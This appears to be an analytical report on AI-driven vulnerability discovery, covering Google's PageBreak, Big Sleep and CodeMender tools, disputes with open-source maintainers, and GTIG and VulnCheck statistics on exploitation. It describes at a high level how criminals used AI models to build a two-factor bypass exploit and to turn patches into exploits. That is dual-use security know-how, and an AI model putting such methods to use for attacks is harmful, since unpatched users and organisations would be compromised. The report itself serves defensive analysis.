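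Cross-site scripting, or XSS, happens when a website mistakenly runs code that an attacker supplied. For example, a site might copy text from a web address into a page without first making it harmless. The visitor's browser then treats the attacker's code as part of the trusted site, which may let the code read private data or act in the visitor's name.

PageBreak's language model suggests a way to do this and passes the idea to a validator, an ordinary program with no AI. The validator puts JavaScript into the suspect input and checks whether a browser runs it. Google says false alarms are close to zero for the kinds of flaw tested this way. The validator does the same job as Big Sleep's crash test and has the same limit, because neither can confirm a type of flaw that nobody has written a test for.

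One flaw the AI found involved a script on apis.google.com. The server copied part of the web address into the script, but the cache, which stores responses for reuse, ignored that part when matching requests to stored responses. An attacker could have requested an altered script, which the cache could then have delivered to other people.

何 (2026), in *Google 推 AI 系統 PageBreak 自動揪自家應用程式安全漏洞*, adds that only two of the flaws were in applications built on Google's "high-assurance" web frameworks, which are designed to prevent such mistakes. One cannot calculate a rate without knowing how many of those applications PageBreak tested, but the contrast suggests that safer frameworks may matter more than better tools for finding flaws. Google has not published a full list of affected applications or a breakdown by severity.

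Google also told reporters that PageBreak relies on the company's single shared code store and its large internal scanning system, so a small start-up would struggle to copy it. This complicates the 2024 argument that AI would bring expertise to organisations that have none, although small firms still benefit if they use Google's applications.

### Who should do the repairs?

Google can assign its own engineers to fix flaws in Chrome, but open-source projects often depend on volunteers. One such project is FFmpeg, free software that Chrome and many other programs use to process sound and video. The FFmpeg dispute of August to November 2025 was about what a rich company owes volunteers when it reports a flaw. FFmpeg's volunteers said that Google's AI-generated reports had delayed a release, and that Google should send patches or money as well.

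Google's AI found a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for the video format of a 1995 LucasArts game. FFmpeg's developers fixed it but complained of "CVE slop". They objected to its priority, since hardly anyone plays such files. The case for reporting it is that a malicious file in that format may be enough to attack a program that includes the decoder and opens files automatically, even if the user never plays such files.

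This is a different problem from false reports, which only waste volunteers' time. Google's FFmpeg report described a real flaw, so the volunteers' work led to a repair, but Google had still decided how they would spend their time. Better checking reduces the time wasted on false reports, but it can give those who report flaws more control over volunteers' time, because a project cannot dismiss a report that comes with a working demonstration.

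AI findings can need considerable filtering. SecurityBrief describes another system, from Google Cloud, that produced tens of thousands of findings in web extensions and open-source projects. Reviews of these uncovered dozens of flaws, 12 of which had CVE numbers at the time of the report. If Google had sent every raw finding to the projects, volunteers would have had to do most of that sorting.

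Google's disclosure deadlines added to the pressure. If a flaw is fixed within Project Zero's 90-day deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can update. In July 2025 it also began a trial, which included Big Sleep, of announcing within a week of reporting a flaw which product was affected, without giving technical details. Google says deadlines get flaws fixed quickly and let users know about risks. That argument is strongest for companies that have paid staff but might otherwise ignore a report, and weaker for volunteers, who may miss a deadline because they have other jobs.

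Google has since provided some of both things the volunteers wanted. *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2026) announced $12.5 million for open-source security in March 2026, partly to help maintainers, the people who run these projects, deal with a "flood of AI-generated findings". The money came from Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft with its subsidiary GitHub, and OpenAI, but the announcement does not give Google's share. Google also helped found Akrites, a central clearing-house for vulnerability reports that is meant to spare projects some of the work.

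In July, Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced in *From Finding to Fixing* that OSS-Fuzz would attach a proposed fix to eligible reports instead of leaving the whole repair to the project. They acknowledged that many AI-written patches take up more of maintainers' time than they save. Google engineers therefore review each patch during the trial, projects can opt out, and Google sends none to projects that ban AI-written code. The service covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs. Neither announcement mentions FFmpeg, so it is unclear whether the dispute prompted them.

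### CodeMender

The patches come from CodeMender, an agent that Google DeepMind presented in October 2025, during the FFmpeg dispute. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes how the agent starts with a known flaw and uses a debugger and a code browser to look for the root cause, which may be far from where the program crashed. In one case, the crash report pointed to a write beyond the end of a block of memory, but the actual mistake was in how the program tracked nested elements while reading an XML file. A patch at the site of the crash could have left that mistake in place.

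CodeMender checks each patch it writes. It can run the program's tests, fuzz the new version, and compare how the old and new code behave. Another language model looks for differences that might break something, and CodeMender revises the patch if that model finds any. A human researcher reviewed every patch before Google sent it out.

These checks are harder to get right than Big Sleep's crash test, because a patch can stop an input from crashing the program without fully fixing the flaw. It may block that one input but miss similar ones, or break a feature that the tests do not cover. A language model used to judge the patch may catch these mistakes, but it can also be wrong.

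CodeMender can also rewrite code to protect against flaws that nobody has found yet. Google used it to add notes to libwebp, a widely used image library, giving the size of each area of memory. The compiler uses these notes to insert checks that stop the program from reading or writing outside each area. In 2023 an attacker used a libwebp flaw in an iPhone attack that needed no action from the victim. Popa and Flynn say the new checks would have made that flaw unexploitable, along with most similar errors in the annotated parts of the library.

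In its first six months, CodeMender produced 72 security fixes that open-source projects accepted, some for programs as large as 4.5 million lines. Popa and Flynn do not say how many fixes it submitted, so it is unclear whether the projects accepted most of them or wasted a lot of time reviewing ones they rejected. Google did report a success rate for its earlier repair experiment, which fixed 15% of its bugs.

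Google opened CodeMender to business customers in July 2026, as Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026) announced in *Now in preview*. *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CodeMender can now check that a flaw is real before repairing it, by building and running a test exploit in an isolated environment that the customer controls. Kilian and Ingram don't report how many patches were sent or accepted through OSS-Fuzz, so the 72 patches from 2025 are little evidence of how well the newer system performs.

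The Chrome team now uses AI to draft possible fixes for most vulnerabilities. One agent writes several versions and another criticises them, in a loop modelled on ordinary code review. Other agents write tests, which the team says can save a developer weeks, and a developer then reviews the result. Sorting each report used to take a person from five minutes to more than half an hour, and the team estimates that automation saves hundreds of hours a month.

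Even then, users don't have the fix. Chrome's code is public, so attackers can study a fix before it reaches most people, and an update doesn't take effect until the browser restarts. The team is testing two security releases a week and developing a way to replace parts of Chrome while it is running. Since version 150, Chrome on Macs has restarted itself to install updates when no windows are open. Few open-source projects have comparable control over their users' copies.

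### Would attackers have found the same flaws?

A public fix is good evidence that a flaw existed and that somebody repaired it. Whether the repair prevented an attack depends on whether attackers would otherwise have found the flaw. They might soon have found the 13-year-old Chrome flaw, or they might have missed it for another 13 years, and a count of fixed vulnerabilities includes it either way. CVE-2025-6965 is the exception because, if Google's account is accurate, attackers already knew about it.

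As reports to Chrome's reward programme for outside researchers surged in 2026, Google changed the rules to favour bugs that added to what its own tools were finding. This suggests that outsiders were reporting many of the same flaws as Google's tools, and that some attackers could probably find them too. The Chrome team has not published the share of outside reports that duplicated its own finds. That figure would be more useful than another total of bugs fixed, because it would roughly indicate how many of Google's discoveries other people were likely to make.

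## Attackers' use of AI and the record of exploited flaws

On 11 May 2026 Google reported a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had made with AI, the first such case it had found. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), criminals working together had planned to use it in a mass attack. The exploit was a script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. The attackers would still have needed valid passwords.

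GTIG had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, although it did not believe the model was Gemini. The script looked like a textbook example, with detailed help menus and teaching notes, and it included a severity score that the model had apparently invented. These details are strong evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it first and then asked a model for the code.

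The type of flaw makes it plausible that AI found it. The tool's developer had written an exception into the code that contradicted the two-factor rule. GTIG says language models are getting better at noticing such logic bugs, which fuzzers tend to miss.

GTIG wrote only that its discovery "may have prevented its use", but The Next Web reported as fact that GTIG had stopped the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own errors probably hindered the attack, and that a patch is now available. As with CVE-2025-6965, outsiders cannot check GTIG's account, because GTIG named neither the tool nor the criminals.

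Attackers are also using AI on flaws that are already public. GTIG saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse CVEs and test exploits for them. GTIG thought the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI.

### Twice as many disclosures

GTIG published broader statistics for January 2025 to August 2026 on 30 September in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. The number of exploited flaws also rose, but from a much lower base. The table gives monthly averages. The n-day row is the difference between the two rows above it, and the last row is based on the totals of 28 for 2025 and 75 for the first eight months of 2026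 in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026).

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days | 2.5 | 7 |
| Flaws that GTIG rates high-risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |

N-days account for about three-fifths of the increase. GTIG suggests that attackers may find it easier to use AI on patches and published details than to discover new flaws. Zero-days rose less, and August had 22 of them, compared with an average of a little over nine in the other seven months. In 2024 Google expected AI to reduce zero-day attacks, but the count has risen, though nobody knows how high it would have been if defenders had not used AI.

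A CVE entry records that somebody found a flaw, which may have been in the software for years, so the doubling of disclosures does not mean that software became twice as dangerous in eight months. Software makers themselves found many of the flaws behind the record numbers, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). Oracle, for example, patched 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July 2026 update, up from 309 a year earlier.

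GTIG found known attacks on only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. With 141 exploited flaws, that implies roughly 61,000 disclosures in eight months.

The total also depends on how projects assign CVE numbers, which some open-source projects do automatically. Antipov's *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей* (2026) reports that about 5,000 of the entries mention the Linux kernel, the operating system's core program, which controls the hardware. GTIG found no exploited zero-days among them, while the average rate would have produced about seven. Risky Bulletin's *Linux kernel discloses 442 CVEs as AI bugpocalypse settles in* reports that the project published 442 entries in three days, probably after people found the bugs with AI. According to TechSpot (2026), most documented kernel CVEs are low-priority or affect obsolete drivers and old features.

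Some of the Linux entries are still dangerous. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, lists a kernel flaw called Copy Fail among those that attackers were actively exploiting in 2026. The flaw lets an ordinary user take full control of a machine. GTIG's zero-day count excludes attacks that begin after a patch is available, the kind that grew most in 2026.

The number of newly disclosed flaws that GTIG rates high-risk rose 167%, from 131 in January to 350 in August. These flaws accounted for only 219 of the 5,695 additional monthly disclosures, but attackers were exploiting high-risk flaws about four times as often as in 2025. The total number of CVEs is therefore a poor measure of danger, because it includes thousands of flaws that few attackers would want and hides faster growth among the small number that matter most.

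### The flaws that AI finds

Half of the vulnerabilities that GTIG judged likely to be AI discoveries allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker remotely run their own code on someone else's machine. Among other vulnerabilities, the share was 26%. The likely AI discoveries were also more often rated medium-risk (58% against 28%) and less often rated low-risk (39% against 69%). The shares rated high-risk were almost the same (4% against 3%).

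The choice of targets may explain much of this. Researchers tend to point AI agents at critical components where a mistake is likely to be serious, such as C and C++ libraries and the software that keeps virtual machines apart. Human researchers who searched only that code might also find a high proportion of serious flaws. GTIG thinks the pattern largely reflects how researchers use the agents. Testing whether AI is especially good at finding serious flaws would require people and agents to search the same code.

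The labels add more uncertainty because CVE records have no standard way to indicate that AI found a flaw, so the "other" group must contain some AI discoveries. Researchers may also be more likely to publicize AI's role when the find is impressive, which would make the labelled flaws more serious, on average, than AI's discoveries as a whole.

### CVE-2026-1731

An AI's discovery of a software flaw can quickly lead to attacks on people who have not installed the fix. Hacktron AI, an autonomous research agent, found CVE-2026-1731 in two BeyondTrust products that companies use to access and manage computers remotely. The flaw let an outsider run commands on the system without logging in. BeyondTrust released a fix in early February 2026.

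GTIG saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure. Five more groups were exploiting it by the seventh day. Markovic reports that the attackers stole data and installed malware, including programs that mine cryptocurrency on victims' computers.

Hacktron AI's work protected customers who updated immediately but left everyone else with an n-day, a publicly known flaw they had not yet patched. Keeping the flaw secret might not have been safer, because attackers could have found it before anyone had a fix.

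The case is better evidence about disclosure than about attackers' use of AI, because an AI agent found the flaw but people could have written the exploits. GTIG describes confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws as an early indicator, not an established trend.

### How long defenders have

Security companies track time-to-exploit, the number of days between a patch's release and the first known attack on the flaw. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) reports that the mean in Mandiant's 2026 figures had dropped to minus seven days. For a single flaw, a negative number means attackers were using it before its patch was released.

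Czarniak takes the figure to mean that attackers often exploit vulnerabilities a week before there is a patch. A mean cannot show that, because a few very early attacks can outweigh many later ones. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it. The mean is (9 × 5 − 115) ÷ 10, or minus seven days, although nine of the ten attacks came after the patch. Installing updates within four days would stop those nine, but stopping the tenth would require a different defence, such as finding the flaw before attackers do.

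Figures from VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, look very different. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a median of 80 days from a CVE's publication to known exploitation for the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers had exploited 23% of the flaws on or before the day of publication, down from 29%.

A median is much less affected by a few extreme cases than a mean, and VulnCheck measures from the CVE's publication rather than the patch's release. VulnCheck also counts a wider range of attacks. It recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in six months, compared with GTIG's 141 in eight, and a third of the 495 were in content management systems, the software behind many websites. Neither the median nor the mean shows how long a particular company has to patch, but both VulnCheck and GTIG find that the interval is getting shorter.

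The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now recommends patching in as little as three days when a flaw is under attack, easy to exploit automatically or exposed to the public. Three days would barely have been quick enough for CVE-2026-1731. Most British businesses have no policy of updating within two weeks.

### Turning patches into exploits

In November 2026 Google reported that attackers had used an AI framework to turn security patches into exploits without human involvement (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) found the framework, along with data taken from victims, on a server that its operator had left exposed. Two months earlier, in the previous edition of the same report, GTIG had said it had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets.

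The stolen data does not prove that the automatic exploits worked, because the server also held more conventional attack tools. The discovery shows that attackers have built such a system and connected it to a real operation, but judging how much danger it adds would require knowing its success rate.

GTIG thinks n-days suit AI because the material to study is limited. A patch narrows the search much as an old flaw does in variant analysis.

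Two flaws in PaperCut, a system for managing printers, show how little time defenders can have. Attackers were already exploiting them as zero-days in late August 2026. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers, including some at Huntress, had used language models to produce working exploits. A separate campaign began four days after disclosure and hit hundreds of organisations. The monitoring company GreyNoise believes those attackers also built their exploits with language models. In one case, they gained control of an organisation's whole network within minutes of getting in.

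Attacks may now begin within days of a patch's release, so an organisation that cannot update quickly has to make its systems harder to reach in the meantime. Czarniak recommends keeping management tools off the public internet and dividing networks so that an intruder cannot easily move between parts. Autonomous attack tools leave many traces, which for now makes them easier to detect.

### Independent figures and missing cases

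The best independent check on Google's account is less alarming. Garrity combined two lists of AI-found vulnerabilities, 1,061 in all, and found confirmed exploitation of 14, or 1.3%, close to VulnCheck's figure of 1.4% for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Newly exploited flaws grew by 10% over the previous six months, while CVEs grew by 45%. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, roughly the same as in earlier periods. Garrity concludes that the evidence so far does not justify the hype about AI discovery, and that giving defenders better models is more likely to help them than to help attackers.

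The 1.3% should be compared with VulnCheck's own 1.4%, not GTIG's 0.23%, because VulnCheck records far more exploitation of every kind than GTIG does. The gap between 1.3% and 0.23% is therefore not evidence that attackers prefer AI-found flaws. The comparison with 1.4% is also imperfect, because that figure divides all newly exploited flaws, including old ones, by the number of CVEs published in the same period. The AI-found flaws are probably newer on average and have had less time to attract attacks. With only 14 cases, the data also fit a true rate anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%.

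Garrity's figures end in June, before monthly disclosures exceeded 10,000 by GTIG's count and before zero-days jumped in August. Several of the main AI bug-hunting programmes started only in April or May. Garrity also warns that evidence of exploitation often appears long after a CVE does. Kaspersky found that the number of Windows users who encountered exploits fell to an 18-month low in the second quarter of 2026, but its figures also don't cover the summer.

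All of these records undercount AI's role. Cloud companies often fix AI-found flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE number, and Epoch AI notes that public counts omit flaws researchers have found but not yet disclosed. Attackers have even less reason to disclose their methods. The criminals in the May case left an invented severity score in their script, which a more careful group could have deleted. Google can watch for misuse of Gemini, but to detect misuse of other companies' models it relies largely on evidence attackers leave behind.

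The count of attacks is incomplete too. Google Threat Intelligence Group says its 2025 zero-day figures may not include every case and could change as past incidents come to light. VulnCheck runs real, deliberately vulnerable machines to attract attackers, and saw 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws used against those machines. Only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's official list of exploited vulnerabilities.

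Google has a commercial interest in this subject. Google Threat Intelligence Group announced the November findings in a post that also promoted AI Threat Defense, and the May report cited Big Sleep and CodeMender as proof that AI can help defenders. This interest is a reason to seek outside confirmation, but it does not justify dismissing the figures, some of which fit poorly with Google's own forecast about zero-days. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest because it sells information about exploited flaws, but its conclusion that the hype exceeds the evidence does not obviously promote its products.

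Garrity's lists contain 1,047 AI-found flaws with no confirmed exploitation. These probably include some that attackers would have used and others that no attacker would have wanted, but the data cannot show which are which because no dataset records attacks that never happened.
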